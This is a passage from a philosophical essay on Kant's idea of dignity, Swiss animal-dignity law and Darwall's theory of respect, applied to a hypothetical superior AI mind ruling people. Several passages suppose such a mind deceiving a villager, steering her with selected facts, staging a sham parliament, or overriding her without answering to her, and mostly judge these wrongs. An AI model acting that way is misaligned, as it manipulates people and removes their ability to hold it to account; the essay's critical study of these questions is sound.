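Waldron has complained that Kant's word, *Würde*, is closer to worth than to rank. This seems too strong as a point about German, since Kant also used the word for the position of a monarch. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he discusses the dignities, or honorary ranks, that a sovereign can confer, and adds that everyone in a state has at least the dignity of a citizen. That sounds like Waldron's theory, except that Kant thinks a criminal can forfeit this dignity. Waldron's complaint fits the passage on price better, since Kant explains dignity there as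 "inner worth".

Bacin accepts that Kant drew on a tradition but thinks Sensen has described it too narrowly. Pufendorf, whom Sensen leaves out, used dignity to support claims against others, so the connection between dignity and duties to oneself may be Kant's own. Pufendorf also distinguished esteem, by which people in a society value persons, from price, by which they value things. Esteem in this sense could rank one person above another. Kant kept the contrast with price but based dignity on giving the moral law, which in his theory everyone's reason does equally.

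Bacin also thinks that dignity gave people in this tradition a reason for acting, even if it was not the foundation of morality. He cites Locke's three answers to why a man must keep his word. A Christian would say that God requires it, and a follower of Hobbes that the state will punish him if he doesn't. One of the old philosophers would have said that breaking it was "below the dignity of a man". A superior mind could reward and punish people as reliably as any god or state, but someone who kept her word because breaking it was beneath her would still have the same reason to keep it.

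Defenders of the usual reading point to an earlier passage in the *Groundwork*. Kant argues there that a command can bind everyone, whatever they happen to want, only if something has absolute worth, and then says that rational beings exist as ends in themselves. Worth seems to come first and support the law. Defenders add that placing one being above another requires a scale. Cheetahs run faster than people, but nobody thinks this raises them above people, because neither gets its worth from speed.

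Bader offers a third reading in *The dignity of humanity*. He argues that dignity cannot be a type of goodness, because Kant says that only a good will is good without limitation, and not everyone has a good will. Unlike Sensen, however, he thinks dignity has a justifying role. He thinks it is a status that others must respect, whereas a value is something to bring about. Waldron separates status from value in nearly the same way, but Bader finds the distinction in Kant.

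Bader uses a remark by Robert Nozick to show what difference this makes. Kant told people never to use humanity merely as a means. If he had thought of dignity as a value to promote, he would have told them to minimise such use. A superior mind that followed the minimising rule might deceive one village to prevent the deception of ten others, but Kant's rule forbids deceiving even the one. Someone could reply that certain values call for respect and not for promotion. Bader answers that a single value cannot call for both, which it would have to do to explain both the duty not to deceive people and the duty to help them. That answer seems hasty, because a friend's worth is a reason both to leave her diary unread and to drive her to hospital.

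### What people stand above

If dignity is an inner worth, or a status that a being either has or lacks, a superior mind makes no difference to it. The same is true on Sensen's reading, even though he treats dignity as elevation, and nothing can be elevated without being above something. On his account, humanity stands above the rest of nature, and morality stands above inclination. A superior mind might also stand above nature, but that would change neither relation. A woman who returns a lost wallet although she needs the cash has put the moral law above her wish for the money, even if a superior mind could have traced the owner in a second.

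The second stage in Sensen's tradition does allow comparison, because some beings may develop their moral ability further than others. Kant called a will holy if nothing could tempt it, and a superior mind might come closer to this than people do. He explains that virtue only seems to outshine holiness, because people can measure moral strength only by the obstacles it overcomes. He makes this point about a line he quotes from the poet Albrecht von Haller, that man with all his faults is better than a host of angels without a will. So the mind might deserve more admiration than the woman with the wallet, but it would not have more of the dignity that comes from merely being capable of morality.

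All this assumes that the mind is free. Kant recognised only persons and things, and a machine without freedom would be a thing with a price, however clever it was. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he mocks one theory for giving people no more freedom than a turnspit, which turns the roast by itself once wound up. If the mind had no more freedom than that, people would be taking orders from something below them, as Gamburd fears. But the *Groundwork* argues that any being that can act only under the idea of its own freedom is free for practical purposes. A mind that weighed reasons and took itself to be choosing might be free in this sense.

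### Minds on other planets

Kant believed that other rational beings existed. Herrero Olivera (2021), in *Kant y los otros seres racionales*, quotes him as saying in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that he would bet everything he had on at least one of the visible planets being inhabited. Kant held that the laws of nature are the same on every planet, and she thinks he extended the laws of freedom in the same way. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, he writes that the command not to lie applies to other rational beings as well as to humans.

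In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), the young Kant ranked the inhabitants of the planets. He supposed that minds improve with distance from the sun, because the matter that bodies are made of becomes lighter and finer. In a passage that First Things' *Kantian SciFi* quotes, he placed human nature on the "middle rung". The thought of the minds on Jupiter and Saturn may humiliate a man and make him envious, but he can cheer himself up by thinking of the duller minds on Venus. Elsewhere in the book, Kant said that the highest of these beings would marvel at Newton as people marvel at an ape. He also retold a satire about the lice on a beggar's head, which believe they are the masterpiece of creation until one of them sees a nobleman's head and discovers more lice.

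In this book, a being's rank depends on how its abilities compare with those of others. Kant even wondered whether ability determined who could sin. The inhabitants of the inner planets might be too dull to be responsible for their actions, and those of the outer planets too wise to do wrong, in which case only the inhabitants of the earth and perhaps Mars could sin.

Thirty-one years later, Kant gave a different account in his essay "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), which retells the opening of Genesis as a series of steps in which reason frees itself from instinct. Lenczewska (2025), in *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason*, describes the last step. A man tells a sheep that nature gave it its skin for him and not for itself, then takes the skin and puts it on. He dimly understands that he could not say this to another human being. With this thought, Kant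 writes, human beings entered into an equality with all rational beings "of whatever rank they might be". Each can claim to be an end, and nobody may use another merely as a means. VoegelinView's *Kant’s Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* takes this equality to include God. The verse Kant cites supports this reading, since in it God says that man has become "as one of us".

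Kant concludes that people are equal even to higher beings who may surpass them beyond all comparison in natural gifts, and that these gifts give no such being a right to do with people as it pleases. He adds that this equality does not come from reason as a tool for satisfying desires. A superior mind would have far more of that kind of reason than people, but on Kant's view that would give it no claim over them.

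Kant keeps the ranks of 1755, but a higher rank no longer entitles a being to anything, a claim Rashdall later denied. Kant therefore needs a difference between the man and the sheep that does not also exist between the higher being and the man. His answer is that the man can give himself a moral law. Schwitzgebel's unknown capacity Z is a difficulty for this answer, because Kant could not survey every capacity that a mind might have. Kant could reply that if the moral law binds every rational being, Z would have to exempt its owner from that law to entitle the owner to use people, and greater gifts don't exempt anyone.

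Comparison could still teach people about themselves. Clark (2001) points out in *Kant's Aliens* that Kant, in his *Anthropology* (1798), calls the problem of describing the character of the human species insoluble, because it requires a second rational species and experience offers none. Kant ends the book by imagining creatures on another planet who can think only aloud. It seems they would get on badly with one another unless they were all as pure as angels, and Kant infers that concealing one's thoughts is part of the human character. A superior mind could provide the missing comparison. If it showed that people were unusually slow or dishonest, species dignity would suffer, but no individual would lose the standing that Kant describes.

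### Kneeling

In a passage on servility in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that a being that is equal to higher beings has a duty not to grovel to them. As a part of nature, a human being has only an ordinary value, like the other animals, and intelligence merely makes one person more useful than another. But as a person, a human being has an absolute inner worth and so, in the words Bacin quotes, "exacts respect for himself from all other rational beings in the world". Stephen Darwall interprets this as an authority to make demands on others, though Bacin notes that the passage is about a duty to oneself.

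Kant thinks it right to feel humble when comparing oneself with the moral law, but he calls it false humility to belittle one's own moral worth to win anyone's favour. He tells people not to become anyone's lackey, not to flatter and not to accept favours they could do without. People who make themselves worms, he says, cannot complain when others step on them. He also ridicules the Germans for their elaborate forms of address, which he thinks only the Indian castes might outdo.

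Kant also forbids kneeling or lying face down on the ground, even to show reverence for heavenly things, because someone who does this bows to an idol that people have made rather than to an ideal that their own reason presents. He was thinking of religious images, but a superior mind would itself be made by people, so kneeling to it would fit his description better than kneeling to a statue of a saint.

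Sparrow predicts that people would pander to a superintelligence, and Kant's passage addresses such behaviour but blames the people for it. This is harsh on anyone who has to flatter. A tenant who laughs at her landlord's jokes to keep her home hardly deserves to be called a worm. Kant's advice about favours is also hard to follow if one mind provides nearly everything. The beekeeper could do without the mind's wine but not without its medicine. A legal right to the medicine would help, because she would then be collecting what was hers and would not need to flatter the mind to get it.

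### The kingdom of ends

Kant calls his ideal moral community the kingdom of ends. It is a union of rational beings under common laws, in which all treat themselves and one another as ends and never merely as means. The members make these laws and are also subject to them, much like the citizens of Rousseau's republic. The kingdom can also have a supreme head, who makes laws without being subject to anyone else's will. Only a completely independent being, with no needs and with powers equal to its will, can be the head. Duty applies equally to every member, but not to the head.

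Kant evidently has God in mind as the head of the kingdom of ends. A superior mind would not qualify, and being far more capable than people would bring it no closer, because the head must have no limits at all. The mind would need electricity and spare parts, and it could not stop the river rising just by willing it. It would be another member of the kingdom, with the same duty to the beekeeper that she has to it.

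Even the head of Kant's kingdom of ends could not make something right by commanding it. Kant later distinguished the legislator of a law, who proclaims and enforces it, from its author, whose will makes it binding. He allowed that people may think of God as the legislator of the moral law, but not as its author. Similarly, a referee can penalise a foul without being the reason fouls are unfair. A superior mind, however wise, could at most tell people what the moral law required, and they would still have to see for themselves that the law required it.

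Waldron (2022), in *All Kings in the Kingdom of Ends?*, rejects the view that sovereignty in the kingdom of ends belongs to God alone. He reads the kingdom in light of Kant's republican politics and argues that its whole point is for people to think of themselves as sharing in sovereignty. The *Groundwork* somewhat complicates this reading because it includes a head of the kingdom, a position no ordinary member can hold. But the head and the members give the same law. The head differs in answering to no other will, but its reason does not count for more. The members can therefore share in making the law even if none of them can be the head.

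Waldron asks whether dignity belongs inside Kant's model of a kingdom of ends, as the dignity of a lawmaker, or applies directly to moral life, which the model only illuminates. If it belongs inside the model, he has less reason to complain about *Würde*, because a lawmaker's dignity is a rank. Everyone in the kingdom holds that rank, just as everyone is a Brahmin in Vlastos's single-caste society. They would still hold it if a superior mind arrived, since that mind would simply become another lawmaker. But the kingdom is only an ideal, so a person can share in its sovereignty while living in a country where she has no vote.

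### What a wiser ruler may do

Kant's strongest protection is the ban on using people merely as means, which German courts later drew on for the object formula. His example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. The lender cannot share the borrower's purpose, because the plan would fail if he knew about it. A superior mind would wrong the beekeeper in the same way if it invented a disease among her hives to make her leave. Steering her with well-chosen facts would probably be the same wrong, since that also works best if she doesn't notice.

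But a mind that carried her out of the valley purely to save her life would not be using her as a means to anything. The passage on higher beings doesn't clearly rule this out either. Kant denies there that such beings may dispose of people as they please, and the mind could answer that it is acting for her good rather than as it pleases.

Kant says in the *Groundwork* that if others are really ends for me, their ends must as far as possible be mine as well. To help the beekeeper, the mind would have to start from what she wants, which includes staying with her hives. Kant also argues that if nature had intended people only to be happy, it would have done better to give them instincts that chose both their ends and their means. Since it gave them reason, he infers that reason must serve another purpose, which is to produce a good will. A superior mind might offer to do what those instincts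 would have done, choosing people's ends and means for them more reliably than they can. Few people now accept Kant's argument about nature's intentions, but it explains why he would have thought this a poor use of a rational being.

VoegelinView notes Kant's scorn for the "enjoyment of a carefree life, dreamt away idly", which he thought could never satisfy people. He also thought they had a duty to develop their talents, which would remain even if those talents lost their market price. In a 1784 essay on enlightenment, he mocked people who let a book think for them and a doctor choose their diet, and compared their guardians to farmers who keep cattle docile. In 1793 he wrote that a ruler who treated his subjects as a father treats young children, and decided for them how they should be happy, would be the greatest despot imaginable, even if he was benevolent. Kant's reason is that people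 may seek happiness in whatever way seems good to them, so long as they leave others the same freedom, and this would apply even if the ruler were always right.

This rules out governing people to make them happy, but not governing them to make them just. In his essay on universal history, also from 1784, Kant writes that man is an animal who needs a master, because people abuse their freedom when nobody restrains them. But the master must also be human and so needs a master himself, and Kant concludes that the problem has no perfect solution. A superior mind that was just and had no selfish desires would seem to solve it. Kant doesn't consider this, although a footnote here mentions the inhabitants of other planets. He says that if people carry out nature's task well, they may claim a respectable rank among their neighbours in the universe. He also thought that people should have only themselves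 to thank for their progress, as if nature had aimed "more at his rational self-esteem than at his well-being", in the translation VoegelinView uses. If a superior mind governed people, they would seem to owe part of their progress to it, unless building the mind counts as their own work.

Kant was willing to let one person rule but, as Waldron notes, held that a king should govern in a republican spirit. Such a king makes only laws that the whole people could have agreed to. Kant thinks they could not have agreed to give one class of subjects a hereditary right to rule. A war tax that fell on everyone fairly would be just, on his view, because the people could have agreed to it, even if they would vote against it.

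A superior mind could pass the same test. It would fail if it cleared the village to make itself a lake, or if it moved the beekeeper because she would be happier in town. But it would pass if it cleared the village to save the towns downstream and compensated everyone fairly, even if every villager had voted to stay.

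## Dignity ascribed to animals and other creatures

In Kant's account of early human history, man tells the sheep that nature gave it its skin for his use. Kant largely agreed, because he counted animals as things. He thought people should be kind to animals mainly because cruelty to them makes people harder on one another. Swiss law now ascribes dignity to animals, including sheep. Nobody takes this to mean that a sheep governs itself or has the same rank as its farmer, so the sheep is an example of a being that officially has dignity while living under another's care and control.

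### Dignity in Swiss law

In 1992, Swiss voters approved a constitutional rule on gene technology that is now Article 120 of the constitution (Swiss Confederation, 1999). It requires the federal government to take account of the *Würde der Kreatur*, the dignity of the creature, when it makes rules about the genetic material of animals, plants and other organisms. The French version has "integrity of living organisms" instead, which is the subject of the Swiss Ethics Committee on Non-human Gene Technology's *Avis relatif à l'article 120, alinéa 2* (2000). Article 7, the first of the fundamental rights, uses stronger verbs for human dignity, which "must be respected and protected".

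According to Tier im Recht's *Federal Constitution*, Switzerland is the only country whose constitution protects animal dignity, and the principle applies wherever Swiss law deals with animals, not only in genetics. In 2008 the ethics committee also considered plants. Its members agreed that it is wrong to harm a plant for no reason, such as by knocking the heads off roadside wild flowers. This dignity is a kind of inner worth rather than a rank, because a being can evidently have it without standing high in any order.

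Article 3 of the Swiss Confederation's *Animal Welfare Act of 16 December 2005* defines an animal's dignity as its "inherent worth", which anyone dealing with the animal must respect. Pain, suffering, harm and anxiety count as strains on this dignity. So do humiliation, major interference with the animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive instrumentalisation, even if the animal doesn't notice them. "Humiliation" translates *Erniedrigung*, literally "lowering". "Degradation" might be a better word, because "humiliation" implies having reasons to think one's self-respect has been injured, and an animal can hardly have such reasons. If an owner dyes a poodle pink to amuse guests, this can still count against the owner under the law even if the poodle enjoys the attention. The lawyer Gieri Bolliger accordingly treats degradation and excessive instrumentalisation as ethical aspects of animal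 dignity.

The Swiss Act limits only "excessive" use of animals, so it still allows considerable use. Unlike Kant's ban on using people merely as means, this limit is a matter of degree and does not require a dairy cow's consent. The Act also does not protect an animal's life as such, so a farmer may slaughter a healthy sheep.

In Switzerland, placing a strain on an animal, even a serious one, disregards its dignity only if no overriding interest justifies it. *Dignity of the animal*, official guidance from the Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office (FSVO), describes a seven-stage procedure for weighing these interests. The guidance covers vertebrates, crustaceans and cephalopods such as octopuses, and is meant especially for licensing experiments. The FSVO explains elsewhere that the ban on violating an animal's dignity also protects pets. In Switzerland, Sparrow's dog would therefore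 have dignity, but its owner could still stop letting it roam the house freely.

In October 2009, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court reviewed how the harm to animals in an experiment had been weighed against its expected benefits. Neuroscientists in Zurich wanted to study how adult macaques learn to see better with practice, and planned to keep the monkeys short of water so that they would work for drinks. The canton's veterinary office granted a licence, but the canton's commission on animal experiments appealed, and the scientists eventually lost. The court found that the strain on the monkeys was heavy and that patients were unlikely to benefit within the three years of the licence. It added that creature dignity is not the same as human dignity, but that people must in some respects think about other living beings, especially nonhuman primates, as they do about human beings.

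So the monkeys' dignity had some force, but partly because monkeys resemble people. A superior mind that weighed interests this way would give people's dignity more weight the more they resembled the mind. Each time it improved itself, that weight would fall, although people had not changed. The protection people got from their worth would therefore depend on how they compared with the mind, even though the worth itself was non-comparative.

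The weighing more often favours people. In 2017 a Zurich court let another team experiment on macaques, and Swiss laboratories use more than half a million animals a year. *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* (2024) argues that the Act undermines the dignity it claims to protect and ensures that people can use animals merely as a means. That seems too strong, given that the 2009 ruling spared the monkeys. But people wrote the law and do the weighing, and the interests weighed against the animals' are usually human.

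### Forms of life

In 55 BC the Roman general Pompey staged a fight between men and elephants. When the elephants saw they could not escape, they seemed to plead with the crowd, which stood up and cursed Pompey. Cicero, who was there, wrote that people felt the animals had some fellowship with the human race. Martha Nussbaum tells this story to introduce her view that each kind of creature has its own form of life, with its own dignity. On this view, an elephant needs room to walk and other elephants to live with, so keeping it alone in a shed wrongs it even if it is well fed.

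In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum says there seems to be no respectable way to deny that animals and people have equal dignity. But she leaves the question to each citizen's philosophy, because people can agree on what an elephant should have without agreeing on how it ranks. Dignity of this sort does not depend on comparing species, since the elephant would need just as much room if a cleverer species evolved.

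Nussbaum's list of what people need for a dignified life includes taking part in politics. For animals, she replaces this with laws that treat them justly and a human guardian who can go to court for them. A superior mind that followed her method would have to ask what is characteristic of people, and the answer would surely include arguing about how to live together. A keeper owes an elephant room to walk because walking is characteristic of elephants, and the superior mind would owe people a share in government for the same reason.

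The mind might try to satisfy this need with a substitute. Nussbaum reports that the Bronx Zoo, which did not want to feed a tiger live gazelles, gave it a heavy ball on a rope to hunt instead, and that the tiger seems satisfied. The equivalent for people might be a parliament with elections, speeches and late-night votes on matters the mind had made sure were unimportant. But the ball lets the tiger pounce and pull, which is what it wants to do, while this parliament would not give a member what she wants, which is for her bill to change something. She would be furious if she found out that she had spent ten years on matters chosen because they were unimportant.

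In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), the philosopher Lori Gruen identifies autonomy and dignity as the central issues, and counts the millions of pets in people's homes as captives. *animals in captivity* (2024), a set of course notes on her work, lists liberty and "wild dignity" as two things that wild animals lose in captivity. For Gruen, people deny animals wild dignity when they impose human tastes on them and stop them from controlling their own lives. On this view, dignity is partly a relation between an animal and whoever is looking at it, so an animal's dignity can suffer even in a large and comfortable enclosure.

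In February 2014 Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe because its genes were already common in the European breeding programme. It killed four lions the next month. Queen's Animal Defence's *Disposable Captives* (2014) quotes Gruen's response that zoos value such animals, if at all, as "representative carriers of their species' genes". A superior mind could make the zoo's mistake of honouring the dignity of a species while neglecting its individual members. It might preserve the beekeeper's dialect, her recipes and a sample of her DNA, and conclude that nothing important about her village would be lost in the flood channel.

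### Important to whom

Nussbaum leaves the ranking of humans and animals open, but the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the ranking itself makes almost no sense. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that whatever is important is important to someone. A drought matters to the farmer, his cattle and the swallows, and it has no importance apart from its importance to such creatures. The claim that people are simply more important than animals is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out to whom they are more important. People are more important than hens to themselves and usually to one another, but a hen's life is as important to the hen as anything can be.

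This argument doesn't depend on how clever hens are, so it would also rule out ranking a superior mind above humans. The mind might be more important than the beekeeper to itself, to other machines and to the ministry that relays its decisions. But the beekeeper would still be more important to her daughter, and there would be no standpoint beyond these from which the mind was more important. Rashdall needed such a standpoint to rank higher lives above lower ones, but Korsgaard rejects it because she holds that a life can only be good for someone.

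A superior mind could accept all this and still put itself first, as the farmer does when he kills the hen. Korsgaard draws on Kant to argue against this. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as something that others also have reason to respect. They make this claim simply as beings for whom things can go well or badly, and animals are such beings too. A superior mind that made the same claim for its own good would have to accept it from people. A mind for which nothing could go well or badly would not make this claim, but it would also have no good of its own to weigh against theirs.

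Many people will resist the conclusion about hens. Someone who finds a stranger's child and a hen in a burning barn will save the child, and would think it monstrous to decide by tossing a coin. Korsgaard can point out that the child has parents and may have more to lose, but she can't simply say that a child matters more. If people do give that reason, a superior mind could one day give the same reason for saving another machine before the child.

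Korsgaard's argument is only about importance. A superior mind could still outrank people in ability, and could govern them, without thinking they mattered less. But it could not justify demeaning them by claiming to matter more.

### Whether the word adds anything

In *Dignity and Animals*, Federico Zuolo (2016) thinks that "dignity" is the wrong word to use for animals. He says any account of dignity must do something that other moral ideas don't already do, and must be definite enough to guide action. He argues that attempts to extend dignity to animals, including Nussbaum's, fail. If an elephant in a small shed is lonely and in pain, its welfare already explains what is wrong, and calling its life undignified only adds emphasis. In *Against Dignity*, Pietrzykowski similarly contrasts laws based on animal dignity with laws based on sentience, the capacity to feel.

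The pink poodle seems to meet Zuolo's first condition, because there is something distasteful about the joke even if the poodle is happy. Loder, in *Animal Dignity*, allows for such cases by treating dignity as both an inward value and the way an individual outwardly bears itself. The second condition is harder to meet, because owners disagree about what degrades a dog and the dog cannot settle the question. A knitted coat might degrade a greyhound or just keep it warm, and a guide dog's harness might be a mark of honour or of servitude.

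Zuolo's objection has much less force against ascribing dignity to people under a superior mind, because people can say what degrades them. If such a mind wondered whether a wristband for tracking falls would demean an old man, it could ask him, and he might say that the cheerful voice that came with the band bothered him more than the band did. The objection also suggests that dignity is hard to apply fairly when those who have it get no say in what it requires.

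### Rights on the backs of animals

Other critics worry mainly that people might lose something by sharing dignity with animals. Kateb objects that treating humanity as one more animal species tarnishes human dignity by taking away its uniqueness. Some campaigners have a more practical reason for keeping a sharp line between humans and animals. Racists have long compared their victims to apes and vermin, and the victims have answered, as Pufendorf's man did, that they are not animals.

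Kymlicka (2017), in *Human rights without human supremacism*, calls defending human rights "on the backs of animals" philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating. He traces this approach to early supporters of the Universal Declaration, such as the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who wanted to raise people above "animality". Kymlicka (2024), in *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, adds that in the 1980s Henry Shue and James Nickel avoided it by basing human rights on basic interests, such as security and food, and on the duty of institutions to protect people from common threats to those interests. Neither minded if the argument also covered some animals. Kymlicka thinks that recent writers on dignity, including Kateb and Waldron, have brought back the hierarchy of humans over animals, and he cites Waldron's remarks about cattle and horses.

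A superior mind would give people a selfish reason to agree with Kymlicka. It would undercut Kateb's case for human rights but not Shue's or Nickel's, because people would still need food and security. But rights based on these needs don't obviously include a right to vote, since the superior mind might meet the needs better than any parliament.

Kymlicka's claim that the hierarchy defeats itself rests on experiments. In the first study in *Exploring the roots of dehumanization* (Costello and Hodson, 2010), Canadian students who saw a wider gap between humans and animals were more likely to dehumanise immigrants. They attributed fewer of the emotions and traits that people regard as uniquely human, such as remorse, to immigrants than to Canadians. Students who did this also liked immigrants less.

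In the second study, other students read one of four editorials, which described animals as similar to humans, humans as similar to animals, animals as inferior to humans, or humans as superior to animals. Those who read that animals are similar to humans dehumanised immigrants less than the other three groups did. They also felt more empathy for immigrants and were more inclined to see immigrants and Canadians as a single "we". Reading that humans are similar to animals had no such benefit.

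Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2011), in *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, found that describing animals as similar to humans widened people's concern for animals, but describing humans as similar to animals did not. Some students read an editorial saying that animals, like humans, make choices and create their own destinies. Others read that much human behaviour, like that of animals, comes from instincts such as hunger and lust. When asked which of 26 animals they felt obliged to care about, the first group chose 15 on average and the second about 10.

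The evidence is weaker than Kymlicka thinks. He says that stories about human superiority make people more prejudiced, but the 2010 experiment mainly found that one kind of story made them less prejudiced. Later attempts to extend the result have failed. Costello (2012, *Determinants and Consequences of Dehumanization*) got children aged 6 to 10 to see humans and animals as more alike, but Hodson and Dhont (2023, *An integrated psychology of (animalistic) dehumanization requires a focus on human-animal relations*) report that this did not reduce the children's racial dehumanisation or prejudice. Zhou, Bowie and colleagues (2024, *Humanizing animals does not reduce blatant dehumanization by children or adults*) tested adults and children aged 5 to 12. Describing animals as having feelings, intentions and beliefs made the animals seem more human, but participants were just as ready to liken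 another group of people to animals.

The measure is also in doubt. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, noticed that earlier researchers had mostly asked about attractive human traits. When they added unattractive ones, such as corruption and jealousy, participants attributed these more to outsiders, including immigrants. Corruption is as distinctively human as generosity, so participants may just have liked their own group better. The experiments don't show that a sharp line between humans and animals protects anyone, or that blurring it would do much good.

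If the finding about direction holds up, telling people that they are like a superior mind might raise their opinion of one another more than telling them that the mind is like them. No experiment on students can show whether the comparison would change a superior machine's own concern for people.

### Two kinds of legal dignity

Creature dignity protects animals from cruelty, mockery and the worst kinds of use, but other interests can outweigh it and it gives animals no say in decisions. Human dignity in law normally comes with a hearing and a vote, and in Germany no other interest can outweigh it. Korsgaard makes a similar distinction within Kant's idea of an end in itself. A being can be an end because its good counts, or because it helps to make the laws that bind everyone. She thinks animals are ends only in the first sense, while people are ends in both.

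Animals cannot take part in legal and political decisions about them, but people can represent them. The canton of Zurich once had a public lawyer for animals in cruelty cases, Antoine Goetschel. He represented a dead pike because the angler had taken about ten minutes to land it, and he lost the case. In March 2010 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such a lawyer, and Zurich soon abolished its post. In 2022 voters in Basel rejected a right to life for nonhuman primates.

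A superior mind could apply to people the standard that Article 3 of the Swiss Act sets for animals. Before it cleared the beekeeper's village, it would have to list every strain on her, from the noise of the diggers to the loss of her hives, and consider whether it could clear the village more gently. It could not mock her or use her excessively. If it then found that the interests of the towns downstream outweighed these strains, it could move her without disregarding her dignity as the Act defines it. She would be far safer than most people in history have been, but would have no part in the decision.

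The mind might appoint the beekeeper a much better lawyer than Goetschel. But a macaque has no vote because it could not use one, and that reason does not apply to the beekeeper, who voted for years before the mind arrived. To give her only a creature's dignity, the mind would need another reason, perhaps that it already knew what she was going to say.

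## Respect for persons and esteem for ability

If a superior mind already knew what the beekeeper would say about the flood channel, it might see no point in asking her. It might also have a low opinion of what she said, perhaps fairly, since she knows very little about rivers. People who think badly of someone's judgement often treat her as if she didn't matter, but they don't have to.

### Two kinds of respect

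Most people believe that everyone is entitled to respect, but also that some people deserve respect and others don't. In a 1977 article that Lingle quotes in *Rethinking Respect*, Stephen Darwall argued that both beliefs can be true because they concern different attitudes. Recognition respect means giving proper weight in one's conduct to the fact that someone is a person. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or ability. It comes in degrees, and people can lose it.

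Suppose a man who is bad at chess plays a grandmaster. She doesn't owe his play any esteem, but he is entitled to choose his own moves. If she moved his knight for him, he could reasonably be angry, even though the move improved his position.

According to Pelser (2023), appraisal respect depends on how people's excellences and achievements compare with those of others, while recognition respect is a response to a worth that does not depend on comparison. A club champion's reputation may suffer when a stronger player joins, but the newcomer gains no right to make the champion's moves.

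It is possible to take people into account without respecting them as persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) notes that people can also have recognition respect for dangerous things, as a mountain climber does for the elements. If the superior mind consulted the villagers only because they might sabotage its diggers, it would be respecting them as a danger rather than as persons.

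Esteem for ability is also only part of appraisal respect, which in Darwall's account mainly concerns character. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tennis player who breaks the code of conduct. She may lose respect as a player while her opponents still respect her backhand. Conversely, a superior mind might find the beekeeper very bad at hydrology and still admire her for sitting up all night with a sick neighbour.

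### What recognition would require

A superior mind might rightly think little of human judgement in most fields. It could diagnose illness better than any doctor and draft better laws than any parliament, and if asked, it could not honestly praise much of people's work. But whether a decision is someone's to make is a separate question from how well she makes it. Lingle points out that one need not think highly of a decision to respect it. A nurse who thinks a patient is foolish to go home can still help him leave.

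The mind would show recognition through its actions. If the beekeeper complained that its survey had put her hives on the wrong side of the lane, it would have to investigate, reply and correct the map if she was right. If it still planned to clear her village, it would have to tell her why, in terms she could follow and, where possible, check. Some of her refusals would be final, such as a refusal of surgery. But her refusal to leave the valley could not settle the route of the channel, because people downstream might drown.

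Philosophers disagree about how much more respect requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some see it only as a limit on what people may do to one another. Others add positive duties, which may include protecting people from their self-harming decisions. A superior mind that wanted to operate on the beekeeper anyway could appeal to that duty. But the duty seems closer to benevolence than to respect, since the mind could fulfill it without listening to her.

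### The standing to make demands

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall defined respect for persons more precisely. To respect someone as a person is to accept that she can make demands of you and hold you to account if you ignore them. He calls this standing second-personal authority, because one person addresses the demand to another, as "I" to "you". Kant attributes something like this authority to persons when he says that a person exacts respect from all other rational beings.

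Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, gives the example of a man standing on your foot. You might get him to move by showing him, even with just a whimper, that you are in pain. His reason would then be that pain is bad, which is a reason for anyone who could stop it. Or you might demand that he move. Your demand gives him a reason only if you have the authority to make it, and if he accepts that you do, he must also accept that you are entitled to complain if he stays.

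A benevolent mind would always respond to a whimper, as a kind owner lifts his boot when the dog yelps. Darwall also imagines a man who takes great care not to step on other people's feet because he accepts a rule against it. This man may think no reason could outweigh the rule, but he denies that he answers to anyone for keeping it, even to God. Darwall thinks he respects the rule but not the people whose feet he avoids.

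People who build a superior mind might make it much like this man. They could give it an unbreakable rule against hurting people, and it might never knowingly hurt anyone. But if it crushed the beekeeper's hives by mistake and she demanded an apology, it would treat her demand as a fault report. It might fix the fault at once and still leave her demand unanswered.

Darwall argues that no premises can establish this kind of authority unless they already include it. So even if a superior mind cared deeply about people's welfare, it would not follow that it had to answer to them.

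### Honour from above

Darwall later distinguished second-personal respect from honour respect, which gives people what is due to their social position. According to Coates, in *Honor, History, and Relationship*, Darwall thinks honour supports "an essentially hierarchical social order". Honour is upheld through contempt and disdain, which treat people as inferiors, whereas resentment holds them accountable as equals. In an honour culture, even a complaint can be an offence if it comes from the wrong person, as Darwall (2010) illustrates in *La ambivalencia de Smith respecto al honor* with the retort "You… talking to me?"

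Coates accepts the distinction but doubts that people can always apply it. When someone shouts an angry complaint at a friend, the friend may not be able to tell whether it expresses resentment or contempt, and the person shouting may not know either.

In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci thinks that the hierarchical sense of respect is fundamental, and that Enlightenment thinkers, above all Kant, made the decisive shift to an egalitarian sense. Unlike Waldron, who thinks everyone has received the old high rank, Mordacci thinks respect acquired a new meaning.

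A superior mind could give people appraisal respect only where they earned it. It might sincerely admire the beekeeper's courage, but it would be lying if it claimed to admire her engineering. Honour respect would be easy to give. The mind could call everyone Serene Highness, as mediatized princes were called, and have lesser machines wait at doors until people had gone through. But conferring honours would also remind people that the mind ruled them. Second-personal respect would demand much more of the mind, which would have to answer to people and sometimes give way to them.

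The mind might also need more than the right attitude. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, argues that recognition respect consists in a person's standing within social structures, not in how others happen to regard her. He connects this respect with the republican idea of not being vulnerable to another's power, which Sparrow also relies on. If Humphries is right, a mind that answered complaints only while it chose to would not yet have given people this respect, because they would need some means of making it answer.

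If dignity is a place in an order, it requires honour respect, and people under a superior mind could have about as much of that as a duke has under a king. Waldron's theory also requires second-personal respect, because the hearing, legal argument and share in government he wants for everyone are all ways of making demands and holding rulers to account. His comparisons with princes and earls come from the world of honour, but a bricklayer who received only bows and titles would have very little of what Waldron wants for him.

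### Judging who is a person

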